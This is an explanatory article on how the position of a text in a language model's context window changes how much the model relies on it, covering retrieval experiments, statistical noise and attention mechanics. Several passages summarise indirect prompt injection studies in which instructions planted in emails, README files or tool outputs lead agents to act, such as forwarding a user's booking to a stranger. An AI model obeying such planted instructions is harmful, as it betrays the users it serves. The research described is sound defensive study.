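# How a source's position in the context window changes how much a language model relies on it

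## What position means and how its effect is measured

A large language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it. The sequence contains everything the model works from, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, web pages, files, and the model's own earlier replies. A text's position is its place in the sequence, counted from the start. A position effect is any change in the model's output caused by moving a text without changing its wording or the rest of the material.

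The context window is the whole text a model can read at once. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts the response itself as part of the window, along with every message, tool result and image. Current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, enough for several long novels, and most older ones have 200,000. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, according to the same page, which developers call context rot. Because length itself causes errors, a test of position has to hold length fixed.

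### The order of a prompt

Developers send a request in labelled parts, which software joins into one sequence. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that Claude's sequence starts with descriptions of the tools the model may call, followed by the system message, in which the developer sets out the model's job, and then the conversation. In harmony, the format OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, the system message comes first, and special markers show where each message begins and ends.

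Tool use adds text to the end of the sequence. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the question is followed by the model's reasoning, its call to a weather tool, the tool's result and the answer. Any follow-up question comes after these. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many such calls, can read dozens of files, each added after the last. The system message stays at the start. In the sample session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, which simulates the coding agent Claude Code, a system prompt of 4,200 tokens loads first in a 200,000-token window. Late in a long session, those instructions can be very far from the point where the model is writing, while the newest tool result is right next to it.

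Messages also have roles, which are distinct from their positions. According to OpenAI's reference for developers, instructions in a system or developer message take precedence over instructions in a user message. System messages nearly always come first, so instructions with higher priority also tend to appear earlier. An experimenter who moves an instruction from the system message to the user's turn therefore changes both its role and its position.

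In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system scores passages for relevance to the question and passes on the top few, which software usually pastes into the prompt from highest score to lowest. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) archived the searches of a GPT-5.4 agent that was answering everyday questions. Each search returned five web pages, with up to 10,000 characters of text from each. When they replayed these transcripts, the model saw no rank numbers or relevance scores, so it could infer which page had ranked first only from the order of the list. The agent could also run up to fifteen searches for one question. The top-ranked page from a later search then appears after the lowest-ranked page from an earlier one, so retrieval rank and position need separate names.

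### Position in the context, in the document and in time

A fact has a position within its document as well as within the context. For example, the first passage in the context may have the answer in its last sentence. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) tests the effect of position within a document on dense retrievers, which are search models that convert texts into lists of numbers and match them by similarity. The experiment moves an identical span of evidence around a document and changes nothing else. On two sets of documents, position explained between 50.2% and 93.1% of the variance in results for retrievers with skewed training data, and between 1.3% and 12.2% for a comparison model. This bias can affect the context before the language model processes it, because a fact in a part of the page that the retriever gives less weight can lower the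 page's rank and so change where the page appears.

For agents, where a text appears matters too. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) study instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. They keep the planted wording fixed and vary both the surface, such as an email or a README file (the introductory notes of a software project), and the position within that surface (start, middle or end). These two coordinates don't determine the position in the whole context, because the end of a README that the agent opens at once comes earlier in the context than the start of an email it opens an hour later.

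The remaining variable is the step at which the agent reads something. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, planted instructions in the output of one of an agent's first five tool calls. The study separated failed attacks in which the agent read the instruction but didn't follow it from those in which it finished its task without reaching the instruction. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at the first call and 4 of 20 at the second, but in 13 of the 20 second-call trials the agent never reached the text. When it did, the model obeyed in 12 of 18 trials at the first call and 4 of 7 at the second. These numbers are too small to establish a rate, but they show how a step effect can depend mostly on whether the agent reads the text at all. Guo and colleagues guard against this problem in their coding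 tasks by running each task three times without an attack and using only the files that the agent opened every time.

### Moving one source

The basic experiment comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave a model a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, chosen because a search system ranked them most relevant among the passages without the answer. The researchers put the answering passage in one position, asked all 2,655 questions and recorded the share the model got right. Then they moved the passage and asked the same questions again. The texts and correct answers stayed the same, so any difference in score came from the order or from chance. For the models of the time, plotting score against position gave a U-shaped curve, with high scores when the answering passage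 was at either end of the context and low scores when it was in the middle.

Two reference scores help to interpret such a curve. The closed-book score is measured with no documents, so the model answers from what it learned in training, and the oracle score is measured with only the passage that contains the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% closed-book and 88.3% with the oracle passage, so the passage could add about 32 points at most. When that passage was in the worst position among 20 or 30 documents, the model scored lower than it did with no documents.

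Moving one passage always changes the position of at least one other. If the first of twenty goes to the end, the other nineteen each move up a place. Liu and colleagues normally listed their distractors in order of decreasing relevance, and they found the same trends when they shuffled the distractors. An experimenter can instead swap two sources and leave the rest in place, but the result then reflects the movement of both sources, not just the one under study.

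Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the experiment in general terms. Let *q* be the question and *K* the number of sources. A permutation π is one ordering of the sources, so that π(1) is the source the model reads first and π(K) the one it reads last. Let e(π) be the average score over all questions when the sources stand in the order π. For a model indifferent to order, e(π) would be the same for every π. The position gap is the distance between the best and the worst result:

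Δ = max e(π) − min e(π)

Experimenters take the maximum and minimum over only the orders they tested, because twenty sources have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to try. Li and colleagues used 20 documents, put the one containing the answer in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th place, and asked 500 questions per language, which makes 2,500 answers per run. They drew the other nineteen documents at random from the same dataset. Random documents are easier to dismiss than passages that a search system picked for relevance, so a Δ from this set-up and a gap from the original one measure tasks of different difficulty.

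Δ also omits the shape of the curve, which anyone deciding where to put a document needs to know. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 75, 71, 70, 71 and 74% across five positions is weakest in the middle, and one that scores 75, 74, 73, 71 and 70% is weakest at the end, but Δ is 5 points for both.

### Four meanings of reliance

So far the score has been the share of correct answers, but a model can rely on a source in other ways. Suppose a retrieved page gives a museum's opening time as nine o'clock.

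Suppose a page in the context correctly gives an opening time of nine, and the user asks for the opening time. The test is whether the model answers correctly from the page. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct when any accepted answer appeared in the output. A model that already knew the opening time would pass without using the page, so the closed-book score, measured without any sources in the context, also matters.

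If another page gives ten o'clock, the experimenter can measure how often the model's answer matches a given page, and whether that changes when the two pages trade places. This is a more natural measure than accuracy here, and the experimenter may not need to know the true time.

The model may also cite the page. Selvam and Ghosh separate incidence (whether the answer cites a page at least once) from the number of citation markers the page receives, and treat both as visible credit. A citation is weak evidence that the page shaped the answer, because a model can attach one to a sentence it would have written anyway.

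Finally, the page may contain an instruction, such as to forward the user's booking to a stranger's address. The usual measure is then the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model carries out the instruction. Guo and colleagues check this with scripts that look for the attacker's intended result. Rashidi's test requires the attacker's target, such as an email address, to appear in a real tool call, so a model that only repeats the address in its reply has not failed.

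A single model can get different results on each test. It might take the opening time from the page, cite a different page and ignore the instruction. A position that helps a source on one measure may not help it on another, so each outcome needs its own experiment.

### Why observed ranks mislead

Comparing how often a system cites the first and fifth results in its search logs does not isolate the effect of position, because search systems put better pages first. Suppose a model ignores order and cites every page that answers the question. If 80% of first-ranked pages answer it and 40% of fifth-ranked pages do, the logs will show a 40-point advantage for first place even though position had no effect. Statisticians call this confounding, because the quality of a page affects both its rank and its chance of being cited. Collecting more logs will not separate the effect of quality from the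 effect of position.

Reordering the same pages separates the effect of position from the effect of differences between the pages. Selvam and Ghosh looked for pairs of pages from the same search that both supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages, kept the rest of the transcript fixed, and had the model generate only the final answer again. In the original logs, the gap between first and fifth place was 42.3 points. The swaps produced a difference of 7.9 points in the main set of pairs and 0.0 in a second set.

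A controlled experiment can overstate how much position matters in a working system. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that good search pipelines also bring highly distracting passages to the top, with at least one among the first ten results for over 60% of queries. A favoured position therefore makes the model rely more on misleading passages as well as useful ones, and the net effect of position in the paper's realistic tests was marginal. The controlled experiment measures how sensitive the model is to order, but how much that sensitivity affects a user depends on what else the search returns.

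### How chance inflates the gap

Δ cannot be negative, so random variation can only push it up from zero. Suppose order makes no difference to a model, and we ask it 500 questions with the source at each of five positions. Its answers still vary somewhat from run to run, so between any two positions 40 of the 500 answers (8%) might change from right to wrong or from wrong to right by chance.

If each change is equally likely to go either way, gains minus losses will have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 questions. Dividing by 500 gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two positions. But Δ is the difference between the best and worst of five scores. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1.3/√2, or about 0.9 points, and the largest and smallest of five independent draws from a normal distribution are on average 2.33 standard deviations apart.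 Chance alone therefore gives this model a Δ of about 2 points on average, and 3.5 points or more in roughly one experiment in twenty. The expected Δ from chance grows with the number of positions tested, reaching about 3.3 points with twenty.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of such variation. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises from which questions the experimenter happened to pick. The invented example contains only prediction noise, which shrinks when the experimenter repeats each run and averages the results. Four runs per position would halve the standard error and bring the expected Δ down to about 1 point. To reduce data noise, the experimenter would have to add questions, because repeating runs does not affect it.

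It also helps to compare results question by question, as the 8% calculation does, instead of comparing two averages. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models must typically differ by 11 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance if one compares only their averages. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated runs lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

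Real rates of chance variation can exceed 8%. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical transcripts, 15% of the yes-or-no citation outcomes changed, which gives a chance Δ of about 2.8 points by the same calculation. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero does not fully remove this variation. Rashidi did so and still saw an agent take a different number of steps in two runs of the same scenario.

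Li and colleagues report a Δ of 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on English documents, about the same as the invented model shows with no position effect. Their result may still reflect a real effect, since the rate of chance changes in their test may be lower than 8%. Repeated runs could settle the question, and so could the shape of the curve. Chance alone would not tend to produce the lowest score at the same position every time, so a dip that recurs at one position is better evidence of an effect than the size of Δ.

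## Finding a fact: from the U-shaped curve to current models

The U-shaped curve was found in models from 2023, most of which had windows of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues changed the position of the passage containing the answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, enough to put it below its score without any passages. They tested GPT-4 on only 500 questions because of the cost. It scored higher overall but also did worse when the passage was in the middle.

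Liu and colleagues tested whether the position effect arose because models mistook relevant-looking distractors for the answer. When they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors instead, every model's accuracy rose but still depended on position, so relevant-looking distractors could not explain the whole effect.

A second experiment removed ordinary language from the task. The researchers generated lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, with 500 examples at each length, and asked the model for the identifier (the value) paired with a given one (the key). GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list, and the lowest score was 45.6%. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length and position, but it was less accurate at reading. When given only the passage that contained the answer, it answered 76.1% of the questions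 from the first experiment correctly.

The shape of the curve also varied with model size. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did better only when the relevant passage came late in the context, while the 13-billion and 70-billion models did better when it came near the start or the end. The 13-billion model had a 20-point gap between its best and worst positions before it was trained to follow instructions, and a gap of about 10 points afterwards.

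### Smaller gaps in newer models

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 on eight newer models: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, two DeepSeek models and GPT-5.2. The table gives the position gap Δ in percentage points, measured with extended reasoning turned off.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
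| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

These gaps are far smaller than those of 2023, partly because Li and colleagues used an easier test, with distractors drawn at random. But the 2023 models were sensitive to position even with random distractors, so the models have probably improved too.

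Many of the remaining gaps are close to what chance would produce. If 8% of answers changed at random, as in the earlier example, Δ would exceed 3.5 points about one time in twenty. Seven of the eight English gaps are no larger than that, but across all four languages 17 of the 32 gaps are larger, and chance alone would produce only one or two. If 15% of answers changed at random, as in Selvam and Ghosh's replayed transcripts, the threshold would rise to about 4.7 points, and nine gaps would still exceed it.

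Li and colleagues found that most models still did slightly better on this task when the document containing the answer was at the beginning or end of the context than when it was in the middle.

### Size, language and reasoning

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have smaller gaps, with a few exceptions. In the passage test, most of that improvement comes between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, where the average gap falls from 8.0 to 4.1 points. DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B, although its 1.6 trillion parameters are 200 times as many.

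The average gap is 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. The large Qwen3 and DeepSeek models have their largest gaps in Arabic, at 5.5 to 6.3 points, but GPT-5.2 has its smallest gap there. So a team working in Arabic can't rely on a model's English result or on another model's Arabic result.

Language had a much larger effect in the same paper's multiple-choice test, which moves the correct option among positions A, B, C and D. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Its Chinese gap in the passage test was only 2.7 points, so a model can be much more sensitive to position when picking an option from a list than when finding an answer in a document.

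When Li and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, the models' scores in the passage test varied less with position. The researchers then examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of these cases and had missed the most relevant document in 27.7%. The remaining third had no clear explanation. Reasoning therefore seems to help partly because the model compares documents before answering, but it also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

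### When the window is nearly full

Twenty passages take up little of a million-token window. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash near its limit, using scripts of the television series *Friends*. McKinnon, who works at Google, invented 20 snippets of dialogue, such as one in which Monica says her favourite ice cream is honey lavender, and spaced them evenly through the scripts. The model then had to answer 26 questions about them all at once, with reasoning turned off. It got all 26 right at each of seven lengths, the longest of which filled 92% of its 1,048,576-token limit.

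This rules out a dip like GPT-3.5-Turbo's for this kind of question, but not a gap of a few percentage points. Each snippet supplied only one or two questions, and 26 correct answers out of 26 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. The facts were also easy to find because they were unique, nothing in the scripts contradicted them, and the questions did not paraphrase them. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) similarly reports that Claude's accuracy did not dip in the middle of inputs that filled up to 97.5% of the context window. Each question named a drug, a target and an assay (a laboratory test), which together identified a single answer.

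Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. For each question, they put a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant material, and lengthened the material in steps from 6% to 100% of the model's window. Some questions asked for a stated fact, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. Others required an inference, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian, given that Samantha is younger than Julie and Julie is younger than Julian.

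The researchers measured the advantage of each end over the middle separately:

primacy = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

When primacy and recency are both positive, accuracy dips in the middle, and their sum measures the depth of the dip. The dip was deepest when the input filled about 38% of the window for stated facts and about 25% for inferences. Once the input filled more than half the window, primacy fell steeply while recency held steady. For stated facts, primacy dropped below zero, meaning that accuracy was lower at the beginning than in the middle. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on inferences when the relevant text came last, next best when it was in the middle, and worst when it came first. The dip therefore disappeared because accuracy at the beginning got worse.

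Veseli and colleagues also paired questions about a stated fact with questions that required an inference from it. When a model got the fact right, it drew the correct inference 72 to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the fact wrong, the rate was 35 to 52%, no better than guessing on a true-or-false question. Position affected the inference much less when the model had got the fact right. Much of the position effect on the inference questions therefore came from models failing to find the fact.

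### Share of the window and absolute length

An input of 32,000 tokens fills the whole window of Qwen2.5-32B as Veseli and colleagues ran it, but only a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's and about 3% of a million-token window. If the effect of position depends on the share of the window filled, a test that gives every model the same number of tokens compares a model whose window is full with others whose windows are mostly empty. Veseli and colleagues think differences in this share explain why earlier studies disagreed. Studies that used short inputs found a dip in the middle, and one that used about 100,000 tokens did not.

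Within a single model, a longer input also fills a larger share of the context window, so only a comparison between models can separate the effects of length and share. But the six models also differ in training and design, and any of those differences could affect the curve. Liu and colleagues had a closer comparison, between versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 with shorter and longer windows. The same passages filled four times as large a share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's short window as of its long one, and about twelve times as large a share for Claude. The two versions of each model performed almost identically.

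The share of the window that is filled can't be the whole explanation, then, and the Gemini result near the input limit also counts against a universal rule. A window's advertised size is the amount of text the software will accept, which may be more than the model can use well. Finding out how a model behaves with 200,000 tokens requires testing it with that many, because neither the percentage filled nor a result from another model is enough to establish it.

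### Loss from length and loss from position

Adding text can lower a model's accuracy even if the needed fact stays in the best place. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this by fixing the fact's position and varying the input's length with text that contained little or nothing to distract the model. Most models still got worse as the input grew, even with the evidence at the beginning and end.

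Position can matter more in shorter inputs. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), one model scored 52.5% when the passage containing the answer came first and between 32.5% and 40.0% when it came later. With that passage first, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 made almost no difference. The scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, as they would be with a sample of 40 questions, so the size of the position effect is uncertain. Thirty documents is also a very small input by current standards.

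In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four commercial models, varying both the length of the input and the position of the facts within it. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts at ten depths in text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, using ten text lengths up to the longest input for each model. Some questions could be answered with facts stated in the text, and others required inferences from them.

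Length and position had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, which got at least 98% of the stated facts right over the whole grid and 99% at their longest inputs (1,000,000 and 128,000 tokens, respectively). Both factors lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, which averaged 78.7% over the grid but 68.0% at 175,000 tokens. On questions that required an inference, it fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle and recovered towards the end. GPT-5-mini averaged 96.4% over the grid and 89.0% at 272,000 tokens, and its accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through the input.

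The wording of the prompt changed these results. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili repeated the test with an instruction to say when the text didn't mention the answer and not to make anything up. At GPT-5-mini's longest input, accuracy on stated facts fell from 89% to 72%. The errors clustered in the middle and later parts of long inputs, where the model often replied that a fact was missing when it was there. Apparent failures to find a fact may therefore be partly due to a tendency to avoid uncertain answers.

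Shortening the context helps when a model loses accuracy because of length, and reordering it helps when the loss comes from position. Lower accuracy on facts in the middle doesn't justify deleting that text. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text a model has trouble using may still contain the answer.

### Several facts at once

Many questions need more than one fact, and those facts may be at different positions in the input. *Needle Threading* (2024), an early test of this, had models look up as many as 25 values at once. For the stronger models, input length affected performance far more than the number of values did. Gemini 1.5 Flash did equally well whether the values were grouped together or spread apart.

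In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues put two facts at independent random positions among thousands of unrelated ones and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were right at least 98% of the time at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters. The scores are averaged over positions, but an error rate of at most 2% leaves little room for a position effect.

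A harder version hid the facts in book text and avoided shared words between question and answer. For example, the text says that Stuart is a vegan, and the model has to name the character who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. When the researchers also put the background knowledge in the text and asked for the supporting lines, GPT-5 cited the sentence about the character in 95.1% of cases and the background sentence in 98.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 64.6% and 21.4%. These figures also average over positions, so they don't measure the effect of position. A model may also have learned in training what brandade contains, so a missing citation of the background sentence doesn't prove that the model overlooked it.

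Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested models on ten facts at once, using each model's longest input. They scattered the facts in nine arrangements, some with most of the facts near the middle and others with most near the ends. The table compares average accuracy on stated facts across these nine arrangements with average accuracy when the facts were together in one paragraph, placed at ten different depths.

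| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Together | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 98% |

Three of the four models scored at least 17 points lower when the facts were scattered, including Gemini, which had been almost perfect when the facts were together. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 40% of the stated facts right even when they were concentrated at the two ends, which should be the best places for them, so a dip in the middle doesn't fully explain the loss.

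The differences between arrangements are less reliable. GPT-5-mini got all ten stated facts right in the arrangement that favoured the ends and none in one that favoured the middle, and the paper puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about 1 in 90,000. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but the model gave them all in one response. In the failed run it also got every inference question wrong and scored perfectly for not inventing facts, as it would if it had replied to every question that the text didn't mention the answer. The result may therefore reflect one bad response instead of ten separate failures. Repeated runs with new placements of the facts would show how often this happens.

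In a system that searches for its sources, some of the needed facts may never reach the context. Banerjee and colleagues measured this with questions about news articles that each required two to four facts to answer. The ten highest-ranked pieces of text included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions and all of them for only 19%. Better ordering of the retrieved text can do little for such questions until the search improves.

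### Tasks that still show a gap

The strongest models in these tests find a distinctive, clearly stated fact about equally well wherever it appears in the context. Position still makes a larger difference in small models, in some languages, and in tasks where the model has to judge what is relevant or combine information.

Computer code is one such task. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) placed the relevant code at the start, middle or end of inputs of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B answered about 60% of open-ended questions about Java correctly. For the older language COBOL, its accuracy was 40% when the code came at the start. Inputs of this length fill the model's window, so low accuracy at the start fits the pattern that Veseli and colleagues found. But the Java result shows that a full window alone doesn't determine accuracy.

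Position also seems to matter in long personal histories. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether models can use what they know about a person, with histories of more than 400,000 tokens. Accuracy was lower when the evidence was neither recent nor near the beginning. Giving the models compact written memories did not remove the dip, which remained at 7 to 10%. However, the study grouped questions by how far back their evidence lay, and evidence from different periods can differ in difficulty. The result therefore supports a position effect less strongly than a test that moved the same evidence would.

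The same problem affects *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), which tested six model variants on patient records. Accuracy was 59.5% when the answer lay between 20 and 30% of the way through the record, and 37.6% when it lay between 70 and 80%. The best score was not at either end and the worst was not in the middle, although the paper calls this a U-shaped curve. Averaged over wider regions, accuracy was 43.2% in the middle and 45.2% elsewhere, a difference of 2.0 points. The 21.9-point gap comes from picking the best and worst of ten groups, each with a wide margin of error, and some of it is probably due to chance and differences between the questions.

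Models have a clearer weakness when the question is about position. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, asked models for items by their place in a short list. Claude Opus 4.6 got the second item from the end wrong 27% of the time in a list of four letters. In lists of 20, the small model Qwen3.5-9B found items counted from the start 83.9% of the time, but items counted from the end only 16.1% of the time. The models could usually give the number of items in a list, so an inability to count doesn't explain the errors.

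Reasoning helped the larger models here, as it did in the passage test. It raised the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 63% to 94%, though the model still often made mistakes when counting from the end. Such mistakes matter for agents, which may have to find the latest entry in a log or the last of several versions of a file. A model that can find a fact anywhere in a million tokens may still pick the wrong entry when only the entry's place in the order identifies it.

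## Why position matters inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. The last token's vector after the final layer determines which token the model writes next. Most of the computation in a layer handles each token separately. Only one step, attention, moves information between tokens, so a source can influence the answer only if attention carries information from its tokens to the last token.

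Researchers disagree about why this process favours some positions. Some argue that the network's design creates the U-shape before any training. Others argue that models learn it from tasks that depend on some parts of the text more than others.

### Attention and the causal mask

For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It updates token *i* by comparing that token's query with the keys of the tokens it may read, turning the results into weights that add up to one, and summing the values with those weights. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

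A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ), summed over all r ≤ i

The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, never produces a weight of exactly zero. Each layer runs many of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads.

The limit r ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets a token read itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, which apply this mask to the whole sequence. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the mask as a graph whose connections run in one direction, which gives the network a position bias that word sequences don't have by themselves. Every token can read the first one, but only the last can read the whole sequence. If the documents come before the question, the network processes them without access to the question, and only the question's tokens and those after it can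 connect the two.

The encoder in an encoder-decoder model, such as Google's T5, lets every input token attend to every other because it has no causal mask. A separate decoder then generates the output one token at a time.

### A four-token example

Suppose a decoder-only network reads four tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can read. After one layer, token 4 is an equal mixture of all four, so no position has an advantage. The second layer averages again, but over vectors that the first layer has already mixed. Token 1 is still only itself, but it now also makes up half of token 2, a third of token 3 and a quarter of token 4. Its weight in token 4's final vector is therefore

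¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48 ≈ 0.52

The same calculation gives 13/48 (0.27) for token 2, 7/48 (0.15) for token 3 and 3/48 (0.06) for token 4. This is a primacy effect that doesn't depend on the tokens' content. Token 1 gains because later tokens pass part of it on.

In a real layer, a residual connection adds the result of attention to the token's old vector, so part of each token passes through unchanged. Suppose each layer's output is half the old vector and half the attention average. After two layers, a quarter of token 4's final vector is a copy of the original, half has gone through one round of averaging, and a quarter through two. Token 1 then has a weight of ½ × ¼ + ¼ × 25/48 = 49/192, or 0.26, and token 4 has ¼ + ½ × ¼ + ¼ × 3/48 = 75/192, or 0.39. Tokens 2 and 3 get 0.19 and 0.16, so the weights form a U.

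Whether there is a U depends on the number of layers and on how much attention contributes to each one:

| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

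With a share of 50%, the U shape is gone by the fifth layer and the first token dominates. Lowering the share to 10% restores the U shape, even with ten layers.

The lowest weight in each U is on token 3, just before the last token. Only the last token gets the recency advantage, because it keeps a copy of itself. In a chat prompt, that token is usually the end of the question or a marker that opens the model's reply, so in this example the last document would be in the worst place. There must be another reason why models often do well when the answer is in a document near the end.

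*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) applies the same averaging to long sequences. The simplified model leaves out the rescaling of each vector, the feed-forward network (which processes each token separately), positional encodings and, most importantly, content. A trained model's queries match some keys much better than others, so a head can put nearly all its weight on one relevant token in the middle.

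### Positional encodings

Without a mask, attention would give the same result whatever order the earlier tokens were in, so designers add positional encodings, which give the network each token's position. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, m(i − j), from the score between tokens *i* and *j*, so within a layer the weight falls exponentially with distance. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama 3 and Qwen models use, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so how well a query and key match depends partly on how far apart they are.

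Both methods can favour recent text within a layer, while the causal mask favours early text across layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how the two combine. With an ALiBi-style penalty and no residual connections, the weight on a token *x* places before the end, after *t* layers, is proportional (within constant factors) to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

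The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the routes information can take through the tokens in between, and this count grows with distance. The product of the count and the penalty peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1), where x is the distance from the end in tokens, t is the number of layers, and m is the steepness of the penalty. With m = 0.5, the peak is about 15 tokens before the end after ten layers and 31 after twenty. So the mask and the penalty together produce a single hump instead of a U. Adding layers moves the hump towards the beginning, and a steeper penalty moves it towards the end.

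RoPE has a weaker effect. If a model uses only the most slowly rotating parts of its vectors, the weight falls with distance roughly as e^(−c(xθ)²), where x is the distance in tokens, θ is about 1/10,000 per token and c is a constant. At 100 tokens (xθ)² is 0.0001, but at 10,000 tokens it is 1. The bias towards recent text could therefore be negligible in a short prompt and strong in a long one. This may partly explain why early text lost its advantage in Veseli and colleagues' tests as the inputs grew, although Wu and colleagues' proof concerns attention weights and not accuracy.

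### Attention sinks

In trained models, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the sequence. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that nearly 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker in a typical prompt.

Such a large share of attention doesn't mean that the model relies on the token, because attention passes on the token's value vector multiplied by its weight. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker had the smallest value vector of all the tokens, so the sink let the head change almost nothing when there was no apostrophe.

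They argue that this keeps the network from mixing its tokens so much that they become hard to tell apart. To test the idea, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It altered the other tokens' vectors much more without the start marker. A sink may therefore help preserve information from the rest of the text. It doesn't by itself favour the first document, which comes after the marker.

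Attention sinks are avoidable even with a causal mask. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested models of up to 15 billion parameters with a gate after the attention step that can shrink a head's output. The gate weakened the sink, improved performance, and helped the models handle longer texts.

### The case for architecture

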